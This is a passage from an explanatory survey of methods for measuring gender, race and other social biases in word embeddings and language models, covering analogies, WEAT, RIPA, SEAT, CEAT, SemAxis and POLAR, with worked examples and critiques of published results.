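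Ten crowd workers judged whether each of the 150 best pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five workers accepted each of 72 pairs as appropriate, and most of these were definitional, such as queen-king. The paper counts 29 pairs as stereotypical, including nurse-surgeon, softball-baseball and cupcakes-pizzas. It says these also needed at least five votes, but in the full list of ratings 38 pairs have at least five stereotype votes and 29 have at least six. Most workers considered the remaining third, such as mammogram-colonoscopy, neither good analogies nor clear stereotypes.

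The generator selects the pairs with the strongest gender contrasts, so these proportions do not describe the vocabulary as a whole. The workshop paper went further down the ranking, to 1,000 pairs. Workers called 21% of these pairs stereotypical and 32% nonsensical, and about half received no votes for stereotype.

The best-known analogies came from a different procedure. To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to", the standard solver looks for the word d with the highest value of

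cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor)

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the usual analogy software cannot return any of the three input words. It therefore cannot complete "he is to doctor as she is to" with "doctor", arguably the unbiased answer. When they lifted this restriction on the Google News embedding, the answer changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

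These new answers do not show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the restriction, the solver usually repeats an input word, even where a real difference in gender exists. It also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases but conclude that analogies are a poor way to detect them.

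The criticism applies fully to the analogy in the title of Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper, which came from the standard solver. Their generator could not have produced it, since "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th in frequency and they had kept only the top 50,000 words. The criticism applies less to the generator, which searches for pairs of different words rather than for the female version of a given word such as "doctor". But the generator cannot return "doctor" as its own best counterpart, because two identical words have no difference to compare with she-he. The crowd test therefore shows that stereotyped pairs are among the strongest gender contrasts in the embedding, but not that "nurse" is the embedding's best female counterpart for "doctor".

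The generator's output also depends on its settings. Nissim and colleagues adapted the formula to find a partner for "doctor". The original settings gave "midwife", a stricter distance limit of 0.8 gave "doctors", a vocabulary of 10,000 words gave "nurse", and one of 100,000 words gave "gynecologist".

Researchers can also influence the result through what they choose to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and others that reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The query had accidentally been reversed, and the actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". A later version of the paper corrected the mistake and used other examples. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce these, the solver ranked one of the reported answers 7,172nd on average.

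### Class, age and race

The same method works for any pair of opposites with enough words at each end. Words such as "rich" and "poor" would give a class line, and "young" and "old" an age line. Many researchers make the line by adding up the vectors at each end, scaling both sums to length 1 and subtracting one from the other, instead of extracting a principal component. *Online images amplify gender bias* made a gender line in much this way from five female and five male words, then placed 3,495 social categories on it.

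Lines for different traits can be correlated. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women appear younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. In an embedding trained on material with this distortion, an occupation's position on an age line could partly reflect its association with women.

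Race is harder to fit on a line because it has more than two categories. Suppose three groups, A, B and C, are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the line from A to B, group C lands halfway, where it looks neutral or mixed, although it is as far from A as B is. Separating three groups takes two dimensions, and each further group may need another. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for this by using sets of words of any size instead of pairs. They subtract the average of each set from its members and keep several principal components, not just one. A word's position is then several numbers rather than a point on a single scale.

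They also tried a single line from "minorities" to "whites". The occupations closest to "whites" included parliamentarian, legislator and lawyer, while those closest to "minorities" were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. This suggests racial bias, but the line puts every minority at the same end, so it cannot show differences between them.

Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, used such lines to look for associations that researchers had neglected. Of 28 earlier papers on bias in embeddings, 26 mentioned gender, 15 mentioned race or ethnicity, and none mentioned political orientation. He built lines for these traits and for class, age, looks, religion and sexual orientation in seven widely used embeddings, and projected onto each line 3,623 words labelled as positive or negative in a sentiment lexicon. A correlation between the labels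 and the positions meant that positive words tended to lie closer to one end. As a check, he tried lines such as death-life and disease-health, and the positive words tended to lie closer to the expected ends.

Positive words leaned towards youth, good looks and wealth in all seven embeddings. Negative words leaned towards Muslims on a line from Christians to Muslims, and towards conservatives on a line from conservatives to liberals. On most gender lines, positive words leaned towards women, but a line made from male and female first names gave results close to neutral in five of the seven.

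For race, the results depended on which words Rozado used to mark the ends of the scale. First names common among African Americans were associated with negative words in most embeddings, as in earlier work. General terms for ethnic groups gave mixed results. When he repeated the analysis with 16 other lexicons, most showed a very mild negative association for the common terms for African Americans, which had not appeared with the main lexicon.

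The results were fairly stable. The pattern across lines had an average correlation of 0.77 between embeddings and 0.84 between lexicons. Removing a random quarter of the seed words changed almost nothing, and removing three quarters rarely reversed a result. Single word pairs gave conflicting results for single professions, but here each end of a line usually combined several words and each result was based on thousands of projections. The smallest lexicon, the 50 sentiment words commonly used in WEAT, was less reliable and showed no association on the male-female line, although nearly all the larger lists did.

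Rozado concludes that worries about bias against women in embeddings are perhaps overstated. He notes that "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer" lie closer to male words, just as "programmer" and "engineer" do. This shows that not every unflattering association falls on women, but counting positive and negative words is a crude way to measure harm. Rozado himself notes that sentiment lexicons label both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, although one invites sympathy and the other blame. Positive words can also do harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite research on benevolent sexism and give the example of "attractive", which can lead to discrimination against women if it weakens their association with "professional".

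## Association tests for groups of words and for sentences

Single words are hard to place reliably on a male-female line, so Caliskan and colleagues designed the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to compare groups of words. It uses two sets of target words, such as maths words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words and female words. With these sets, the test shows whether the maths words lean further towards the male words than the arts words do. Researchers later adapted the test to contextual embeddings, but the results were much less consistent.

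### Calculating a WEAT score

Call the target sets X and Y and the attribute sets A and B. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

As an example with invented numbers, let X be "algebra" and "geometry", Y "poetry" and "dance", A "he" and "man", and B "she" and "woman". If "algebra" has a cosine of 0.24 with "he", 0.20 with "man", 0.13 with "she" and 0.11 with "woman", its score is 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10. A positive score means the word is, on average, closer to the male words than to the female ones.

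| Target word | Average cosine with male words | Average cosine with female words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Geometry | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Poetry | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Dance | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.08 |

The effect size d is the difference between the average scores of the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

d = (average score in X − average score in Y) / standard deviation over X and Y together

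The maths words average 0.06 and the arts words −0.06, a difference of 0.12. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.0678, gives an effect size d of about 1.77. An effect size of zero means the two sets have the same average. The maximum is 2, which requires all the words within each set to have the same score.

Because of the division, the effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how far apart they are. If every score in the table were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.77.

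The permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce such a separation. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates the difference between the summed scores each time. The p-value is the share of splits with a larger difference than the original one. Four target words, two in each set, allow only six splits, and the original split has the largest difference. If the original is counted too, p can't fall below 1/6, so four words are too few for a significant result. Eight words in each set, by contrast, allow 12,870 splits.

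This procedure treats the words as the sample, so a low p-value means that randomly regrouping these particular words would rarely separate them so well. It does not guarantee the same result for other maths words or for vectors trained on another text.

### Results for gender and race

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from psychological studies and applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. The table shows their three gender results and their main result for race. In each row, the first target set is more closely associated with the first attribute set.

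| Target words | Attribute words | Words in each target set | Effect size | p-value (rounded up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 8 | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| Maths and arts | Male and female | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science and arts | Male and female | 8 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 | 0.00000001 |

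The maximum possible effect size is a better reference point for these tests than 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, because that benchmark is for people, not words. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, point out that the original calculations used the standard deviation corrected for small samples, which lowers the maximum to about 1.94 for two sets of eight words. The career and family test's effect size of 1.81 is close to that limit, so the eight male and eight female names separate almost perfectly.

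Caliskan and colleagues also used names from a field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. In the embedding, the European American names were also closer to pleasant words than the African American names, with effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28 for two lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The match is suggestive, but it does not show that the associations in the text caused the employers' decisions.

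All of these results are relative, so a positive effect size for race can occur even when African American names lie closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. When Sutton and colleagues measured each group of names separately in another GloVe embedding, both groups were closer to words for positive emotions than to words for negative ones, but the European American names were closer still.

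### Longer name lists, other embeddings and other languages

The career and family test used only eight male and eight female names, a small sample of each. Sutton and colleagues first repeated it with the same names but replaced the short attribute lists with the much longer "work" and "family" categories of the LIWC dictionary. The male names were again closer to work and the female names closer to family. They then kept the embedding and the attribute words but used a much larger set of names from an online list of baby names. The male and female names were now "much less separated", with only minor differences between them.

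Only the names changed between these two tests, so the choice of names must account for the weaker result. Sutton and colleagues plot the comparison without giving an effect size, and they don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that "John", "Paul", "Lisa" and "Sarah" are common names whose vectors were learned from a lot of text, while a long list of baby names includes rare names and names that are also ordinary words. The figure of 1.81 applies to the 16 names in the test and probably overstates the separation for names in general.

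The result also depends on how the vectors were trained. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, trained several kinds of embedding on the English Wikipedia. The effect size for career and family was between 1.75 and 1.83 in GloVe, fastText and CBOW (the other training method in the word2vec software). The three versions of the race test gave effect sizes of 1.16 to 1.40 in GloVe but slightly negative, non-significant ones in fastText and CBOW. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had found significant effects in every test with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, so the training method alone does not determine the results either. In GloVe vectors trained on tweets, neither maths nor science was significantly associated with men.

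Lauscher and Glavaš extended the test to six more languages by translating the word lists automatically and having native speakers correct them. Where a translation had separate male and female forms, as with the German words for "friend", they included both. They used fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia. Effect sizes in brackets were not significant at the 5% level.

| Language | Career and family | Maths and arts | Science and arts |
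|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.83 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| German | 1.59 | (0.46) | (0.05) |
| Spanish | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Italian | 1.72 | 1.00 | (0.10) |
| Croatian | 1.83 | (0.72) | (0.13) |
| Russian | 1.87 | (0.59) | (0.37) |
| Turkish | 1.85 | −0.88 | 1.72 |

The career and family association appears in all seven languages, but this test used the same English first names in every language. In the Croatian or Turkish Wikipedia, the result therefore mostly reflects how articles describe people called John or Lisa, many of them presumably foreigners.

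The results for academic subjects are much less uniform. Science is significantly associated with men only in English, Spanish and Turkish, and in Turkish the maths result is reversed. These strong, opposite effects in Turkish are odd because the English versions of the maths and science tests share seven of their eight arts words. Lauscher and Glavaš read the low German values as a sign that German texts are less biased, because the German Wikipedia is too large for a lack of data to explain them. Imperfect translations of such short lists could also explain part of the pattern.

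### How WEAT can find bias in neutral words

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can give a neutral word a biased score when the attribute words differ in frequency. Their proof assumes vectors that perfectly reproduce the text's co-occurrence statistics. In such an embedding, a word is neutral between "he" and "she" if it has the same dot product with both. WEAT instead uses cosines, which divide the dot product by the lengths of the vectors. More frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so equal dot products can give different cosines.

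Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 5 and a dot product of 6 with both pronouns. "He" is more frequent and has length 4, while "she" has length 3:

cos(word, he) = 6 / (5 × 4) = 0.30

cos(word, she) = 6 / (5 × 3) = 0.40

The word scores −0.10 and looks female only because "she" is rarer. WEAT subtracts one target set's scores from the other's, which cancels some of this error. It cancels completely only if both target sets are, on average, equally close to the attribute words overall. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. Pleasant and unpleasant words have no such natural pairing, so the problem is more likely to affect the race result.

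They also proved that with one word in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2. If the two words have scores s₁ and s₂, the numerator of d is s₁ − s₂. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so the ratio is 2 in one direction and −2 in the other, however small the gap. (With the correction for small samples, it would be 1.41 or −1.41.)

Anyone who is free to pick the attribute words can exploit this. Ethayarajh and colleagues did so with "door" and "curtain":

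| Attribute words | Difference in scores | Effect size | p-value | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more male than "curtain" |
| Woman and man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "Door" is more female than "curtain" |
| Girlish and boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |

The p-values of zero result from how the formula counts splits and are not strong evidence. Two words allow only two splits, and the formula counts only splits with a strictly larger difference than the original. May and colleagues also count ties, which would raise each p-value to 0.5. Neither result would then be significant, although the two pairs of attribute words would still give results in opposite directions.

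Caliskan and colleagues never used single-word sets, so the proof about effect sizes of 2 and −2 doesn't apply to their published results. The reversal is still a reason for caution about tests with very short or hand-picked lists. Their lists were fixed in advance by other researchers, which offers some protection.

### The relational inner product association

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association (RIPA), the measure they used to find that training amplifies some gender associations. It is the dot product of a word vector w with a direction b:

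RIPA(w) = w · b

Here b is a vector of length 1, computed from word pairs by principal component analysis, like Bolukbasi and colleagues' gender direction. With a single pair, b is the difference between the two words' vectors, scaled to length 1.

RIPA is therefore the plain projection, except that the word vectors keep their original lengths. The made-up vector for "nurse" from earlier, (12, 5), has a RIPA of 5, not 0.38.

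RIPA avoids both problems. The neutral word in the example above has a dot product of 6 with each pronoun, so its RIPA, (6 − 6) divided by the length of the she-he difference, is zero regardless of the pronouns' frequencies. RIPA also doesn't divide by the spread of the scores, so it doesn't inflate a tiny difference between "door" and "curtain".

RIPA has its own drawbacks. A word's RIPA can be as large as the length of its vector, so words with longer vectors can have higher values. RIPA also provides no p-value. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that vectors alone can't supply one, because the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text. Finally, the choice of word pairs matters little only to the extent that the pairs' difference vectors are parallel, and in real embeddings they are not. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless expect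 king-queen to do as well as man-woman.

### Sentence templates: SEAT

With a contextual model, the result of a WEAT depends on the sentences the researcher chooses, so May and colleagues used a fixed set of sentences in their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). SEAT puts each word into several templates that add little content, such as "This is John" and "John is here". The model turns each sentence into one vector, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

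They applied SEAT to seven models, including ELMo, BERT and the original GPT. The table compares these three with the simplest method, which averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. Brackets mark results that were not significant at the 1% level.

| Sentence test | Averaged GloVe | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
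| European American and African American names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.52 | (−0.38) | (0.19) | (0.05) |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.74 | (−0.38) | (0.35) | (0.08) |

May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that it is absent, so these figures don't establish that the newer models had almost no bias. When they gave the three contextual models single words instead of sentences, even the preference for flowers over insects was no longer significant. If the test can miss such an uncontroversial association, it may well miss others.

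The p-values were also inconsistent. A test of maths and arts should give much the same result as a test of science and arts, and it did with averaged GloVe vectors. But for BERT the p-value was 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, and for GPT it was 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. ELMo showed no sign of a racial association in the two tests with the most words, yet had a p-value of 0.0001 in the smallest test, which should have had the least statistical power.

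May and colleagues suggest two explanations. The templates may carry more meaning than they appear to, so that small differences between them affect the vectors. Or cosine may be a poor measure of similarity for these models, which would also explain the odd results for single words. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) likewise reports erratic results for BERT after adding context to the templates, and concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure of bias in BERT.

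The templates also inflate the sample size. Putting "John" into eight sentences yields eight vectors for the permutation test, but they all come from one name. This probably explains why the sentence tests gave more significant results than the word tests, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller.

With sentences, researchers can test for stereotypes that single words can't express. May and colleagues tested one from research on how people judge successful women in male-dominated jobs. They compared sentences such as "Lisa is an engineer with superior technical skills" with sentences that call the engineer likable or hostile. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant effect in these sentences. Some models did associate women's names with incompetence in templates that didn't mention a job.

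### Sampling natural contexts: CEAT

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, argue that no small set of templates can represent a contextual model. They illustrate this with BERT's guesses for a missing word, which differ by gender in one template but not in another. BERT completes "men excel in" with "science" and "women excel in" with "sports", but it completes both "the man is known for his" and "the woman is known for her" with "wit".

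Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws sentences at random from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. For every word in a WEAT, it takes the word's own vector in a sampled sentence, not a vector for the whole sentence. This gives one effect size. Repeating the draw many times gives a distribution of effect sizes, which CEAT combines with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to combine trials whose true results may differ:

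pooled effect = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + τ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size from sample i, Vᵢ is its statistical uncertainty, and τ² is the variance of the true effect between samples. More precise samples get more weight. The spread of the effect sizes also matters, because a pooled effect of 0.6 could come from contexts that all give about 0.6 or from contexts that range from strongly stereotypical to counter-stereotypical.

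Guo and Caliskan found a significant pooled effect in every test they ran. ELMo had the strongest associations overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The size of each bias varied greatly with the sampled contexts. The strongest associations were for people who belong to two minority groups, such as African American women and Mexican American women.

SEAT and CEAT therefore give contradictory results for the same families of models. ELMo had slightly negative effect sizes for race and careers in the SEAT results above, but it was the most biased model in the CEAT results. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

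SEAT may understate bias because it uses vectors for whole sentences. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) compared these with vectors for single words in context, and reported that sentence vectors can hide bias that is visible in the word vectors.

CEAT's results also depend on where its sentences come from. If Reddit users tend to mention certain names in hostile comments, the hostility can affect the names' vectors. CEAT then measures the prejudice in the comments together with the associations the model learned in training. SEAT's templates avoid this problem, but people rarely write sentences like them.

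The tests also differ in statistical power. CEAT averages a very large number of samples, which makes its estimates so precise that even a small effect becomes significant. The sizes of its effects therefore matter more than the fact that all of them were significant.

Guo and Caliskan also note that the models with the weakest pooled effects were those whose vectors depend most on context. If more of a word's vector comes from the surrounding sentence, any fixed association makes up a smaller part of it, and random sentences add noise to the comparison. GPT-2's low score may reflect this dilution rather than a more balanced model, but four models are too few to tell.

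These SEAT and CEAT results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2018 and 2019, and the versions of BERT and GPT-2 that Guo and Caliskan tested had fewer than 120 million parameters. They could not test GPT-3 because OpenAI did not give researchers access to its vectors. But the choice between artificial and natural sentences arises for any contextual model.

### Whether the sentence changes an occupation's gender

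If a sentence states that a plumber is a woman, a contextual model should take that into account, but the tests so far treat context as unwanted variation. Zhao and colleagues found in 2019 that ELMo's vector for an occupation word contained some gender information from the rest of the sentence.

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, found the opposite in a small Dutch BERT model trained from scratch on 508 books. To find a gender direction, they collected the vectors of words such as "koning" and "koningin" (king and queen) in natural sentences and trained a linear classifier to separate the male words from the female words. The classifier was correct for more than 92% of the vectors.

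They then projected occupation words from 5,148 short sentences, such as "Zij is een loodgieter" (she is a plumber), onto this direction. They counted a result as correct if the occupation's vector was on the side of the person's stated gender. Accuracy was 82.5% when the person's gender matched the majority in the occupation and 43.7% when it did not.

Many Dutch occupations have an unmarked form, which was historically male but now serves for everyone, and a female form with a suffix, as in "verpleger" and "verpleegster" (nurse). For women in mostly male occupations, accuracy was 83% with the female form and only 9% with the unmarked one. The effect of the sentence is easiest to see if the accuracy figures for unmarked forms are converted into the share of vectors on the female side:

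| Occupation (unmarked form) | Sentence about a woman | Sentence about a man |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly female workforce | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male workforce | 9% | 7% |

Changing the occupation made a large difference, but changing the person from a man to a woman made almost none. By this measure, the model's contextual vectors behaved much like static ones.

The measure could miss smaller shifts because it only detects whether a vector crosses zero. Klein and colleagues also leave the classifier's intercept, a constant that sets the position of the boundary, out of the score, so zero may not be the midpoint between male and female. They acknowledge that their direction mixes the meaning of words with their form. A vector may land on the female side because of a suffix that also occurs in the female words used to train the classifier.

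Although the model is recent, it is no guide to current large language models, because its corpus of about 26 million words is tiny by present standards. A model trained on so little text may not have learned to connect a pronoun with a later noun. Klein and colleagues chose a small model so that they could follow its training step by step, and they found that gender became clearly separable only after about 20 passes through the text.

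### Separating grammatical gender from social gender

In languages where every noun has a grammatical gender, a word can lie near female words for purely grammatical reasons. "Luna" (moon) is feminine in Spanish and therefore occurs with feminine articles and adjectives. An association test that does not correct for this will count the effect of grammatical gender as stereotype.

Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for a direction that captures grammatical gender alone. They used vectors from four BERT-like models for nearly 6,000 inanimate nouns each in Spanish and French. The simplest of their three methods subtracts the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns. The other two use standard classifiers, a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis.

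A good grammatical direction should account for the difference between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns, but not for the difference in social gender between paired occupation words such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress). Xiao and Li therefore removed each direction from the vectors and measured how much of the first difference disappeared and how much of the second remained. In the table, 1 is the best possible value in both columns.

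| Method | Share of noun gap removed | Share of occupation gap kept |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.930 | 0.821 |
| Support vector machine | 0.767 | 0.795 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 |

The difference between averages gave the best balance. Xiao and Li suggest that averaging over thousands of nouns cancels out the peculiarities of individual words, whereas a classifier can fit its boundary to them. This matters for studies that took their gender direction from a classifier, such as the Dutch one, although social gender may not behave like grammatical gender.

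The paper's formulas are inconsistent. Some measure the remaining gap along the direction that has been removed, which would always give zero. The reported values must therefore come from the paper's other description, which measures the gaps along a separate direction for the gender of people.

Xiao and Li also compared artificial templates with natural sentences from Wikipedia, and concluded that templates give the purest grammatical direction. Templates removed slightly more of the noun gap in all six combinations of language and model, but on the combined score for both goals, with all nouns weighted equally, each type of sentence did better in three combinations. The largest difference was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so for this purpose the choice of sentences mattered far less than the choice of method.

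## Describing a word by many labelled scales at once

Gender directions and association tests check for a bias that researchers already suspect, such as "nurse" leaning female. An alternative is to place a word on hundreds of scales, such as soft-hard or clean-dirty, and see which describe it best. This can reveal associations that nobody thought to test. But many of the scales overlap, and with some methods a word's score on one scale depends on which other scales are in the set.

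### The semantic differential

The idea of describing words by many scales comes from psychology. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967; first published in 1957) introduced the "semantic differential" and presented it as a general measurement technique rather than a specific test. *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential* (Fennell and Baddeley, 2013) describes a procedure in which participants see a concept and rate it on as many as 50 scales. Each scale usually has seven points between two contrasting adjectives, such as clean and dirty, with a neutral midpoint. Averaging the participants' ratings gives the concept one number per scale. Together these numbers form a vector, like a word embedding, but they come from people's answers and each has a label.

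*Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales, including large-small, brave-cowardly and bass-treble. Osgood and his colleagues then used factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis, to find groups of scales on which the ratings rose and fell together. They found three main factors: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Fennell and Baddeley write that these three account for about half of the variation in ratings across many languages and cultures, and that evaluation is almost always the most important.

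Dodds and colleagues dispute that these are the right three dimensions. Later researchers renamed them valence, dominance and arousal, and asked people to rate words on them directly. The three are supposed to be independent, but in ratings of nearly 14,000 English words, valence and dominance had a correlation of 0.72. In a more carefully built set of over 20,000 words and phrases, it was still 0.49. Dodds and colleagues propose power, danger and structure instead. Whichever three dimensions are better, the correlations show that scales with different names can partly measure the same thing, even when people do the rating.

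Word counts also partly predict ratings of this kind. Fennell and Baddeley searched blog posts for about 1,000 concepts and counted how often each occurred in a post with one of eleven good words, such as "honest", or one of ten bad words, such as "cruel". The balance between good and bad words accounted for about a third of the variation in evaluation ratings. The best count-based predictors of potency and activity accounted for only about 15% and 7% of the variation in those ratings. If co-occurrence carries more information about good and bad than about other traits, good-bad scales built from word vectors may also be more reliable than other scales.

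### SemAxis: measuring similarity to 732 scales

*SemAxis* takes the ratings from an embedding instead of from people. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018) collected antonym pairs from ConceptNet, a database of relations between concepts. They removed pairs that crowd workers judged not to be opposites, such as "5" and "3". They also removed near-duplicates, such as advisedly-accidentally when purposely-accidentally was already included, and pairs with words missing from the Google News embedding. This left 732 scales.

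To make a scale more robust, they add to each of its two words that word's closest neighbours in the embedding. They average the vectors at each end and subtract one average from the other. A word's score is its cosine with the difference:

score(w) = cos(w, average of one end − average of the other end)

This method repeats the calculation that places a word on a male-female line, once for each of 732 scales. Each score is independent of the other scales, so adding a 733rd would not change the existing scores.

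The scales overlap little on average. The mean absolute cosine between two of them is 0.062, compared with about 0.046 for random directions in 300 dimensions. An and colleagues conclude that the scales cover diverse meanings. That is fair for a typical pair, but the researchers had already removed the most similar scales, and some pairs could still overlap a lot despite the low average.

How well a scale works depends heavily on the words at its ends. An and colleagues tested 100 pairs, each with one positive and one negative word, on how well they separated the positive words in a sentiment lexicon from the negative ones. They measured the chance that a random positive word would score higher than a random negative one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The average was 78.2%, but good-bad reached 92.4% and happy-evil only 67.2%. Adding each end word's ten nearest neighbours to its end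 of the scale raised the average to 80.6% and the minimum to just over 71%.

Neighbours can also add the wrong meaning. Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, point out that one SemAxis scale runs from "green" to "experienced", but the nearest neighbours of "green" include "red" and not "inexperienced".

An and colleagues tested only the good-bad scale against human labels, but argue that the result should hold for other scales built in the same way. This is doubtful because good-bad is the strongest dimension in people's ratings and probably the easiest to recover from text. Success with it is therefore weak evidence that a scale such as loose-monogamous would also match human labels.

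An and colleagues also used SemAxis to compare online communities, after further training an embedding on each community's comments. On a Reddit forum where people ask women questions, "men" appeared less monogamous, less social and more unapologetic than on the corresponding forum for men. They say this agrees with a common stereotype. But with 732 scales to choose from, some differences will fit a stereotype by chance, and they did not measure how much the scores vary between two random halves of one forum.

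Scores need checking against the text. An and colleagues also found that "immigration" scored as more positive among supporters of Donald Trump than among supporters of Bernie Sanders. When they read the comments, they saw Trump supporters writing that they "agree" with or "support" banning immigration. These positive words described the writers' attitude to the ban, but they moved the vector for "immigration" because they occurred near it.

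### POLAR: rebuilding a word from 1,468 scales

POLAR, which Mathew and others introduced in 2020, starts from similar material. It takes 1,468 pairs of antonyms and subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair. It can use any finished static embedding and needs neither retraining nor the original text. The difference from SemAxis lies in the next step. SemAxis compares the word with one scale at a time, while POLAR finds the amounts of all the scales that add up to the word:

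p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₙaₙ = x

Here x is the word's vector, a₁ to aₙ are the antonym differences, and p₁ to pₙ are the word's new coordinates, one per scale. If the differences form the rows of a matrix a, the equation becomes aᵀp = x, so p = (aᵀ)⁻¹x.

An ordinary inverse exists only if there are exactly as many scales as dimensions, so POLAR uses the Moore-Penrose generalised inverse. With fewer scales than dimensions, this gives the combination of scales that comes closest to x. With more scales than dimensions, there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the generalised inverse gives the one whose squared coordinates have the smallest sum.

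A POLAR coordinate is therefore not a projection, as an invented example in two dimensions shows. Let the male-female scale be (1, 0), with positive numbers on the male side, and the hard-soft scale (0.6, 0.8), with positive numbers on the hard side. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6, so hard words tend to be male in this space. A word at (0.3, 0.8) has these projections:

male-female: 0.3 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.3

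hard-soft: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82

To find the POLAR coordinates, start with the second entry of the word. Only the hard-soft scale has anything in that position, so its coordinate must be 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. One unit of hard-soft also adds 0.6 to the first entry, but the word has only 0.3 there. The male-female coordinate has to remove the excess:

−0.3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.8)

| Scale | Projection | POLAR coordinate |
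|---|---|---|
| Male-female (positive is male) | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Hard-soft (positive is hard) | 0.82 | 1 |

The word leans male by projection and female by POLAR coordinate. SemAxis would agree with the projection, because dividing by the length of the word's vector doesn't change the sign. For scales of length 1, whenever the coordinates rebuild the word exactly, the two measures have a simple relation:

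projection on a scale = its own coordinate + Σ (cosine with another scale × that scale's coordinate)

In the example, this is −0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.3. With 1,468 scales, the sum has 1,467 terms, so even small overlaps can add up to more than the scale's own coordinate.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The projection measures how far the word leans male overall, including any maleness that comes with being hard. The POLAR coordinate measures how much of the male-female scale is still needed to describe the word after accounting for hard-soft, much as a regression coefficient measures the effect of one variable with the others held constant. Readers will usually take "leans male" to mean the projection. Of the two, only the projection can be traced directly to co-occurrence rates in the text.

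The coordinate also depends on which other scales are in the set. Without the hard-soft scale, the word's best-fit male-female coordinate would be 0.3, the same as the projection. If the set contained hard-soft and two identical gender scales, perhaps labelled male-female and masculine-feminine, the two gender coordinates would still have to add up to −0.3. Splitting that total equally gives the smallest sum of squares, so each would be −0.15. A small score on every gender scale could therefore mean that the word has little to do with gender, or that the set has many gender scales.

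### Why the number of scales matters

POLAR coordinates become unstable when some scales nearly repeat others. Suppose the hard-soft scale were (0.96, 0.28), almost parallel to male-female. The word at (0.3, 0.8) would then have coordinates of about −2.44 on male-female and 2.86 on hard-soft, two large numbers that mostly cancel out. If the word's second entry fell from 0.8 to 0.7, its male-female coordinate would change from −2.44 to −2.10, although its projection on that scale would still be 0.3. With the original pair of scales, the same change would move the coordinate only from −0.30 to about −0.23.

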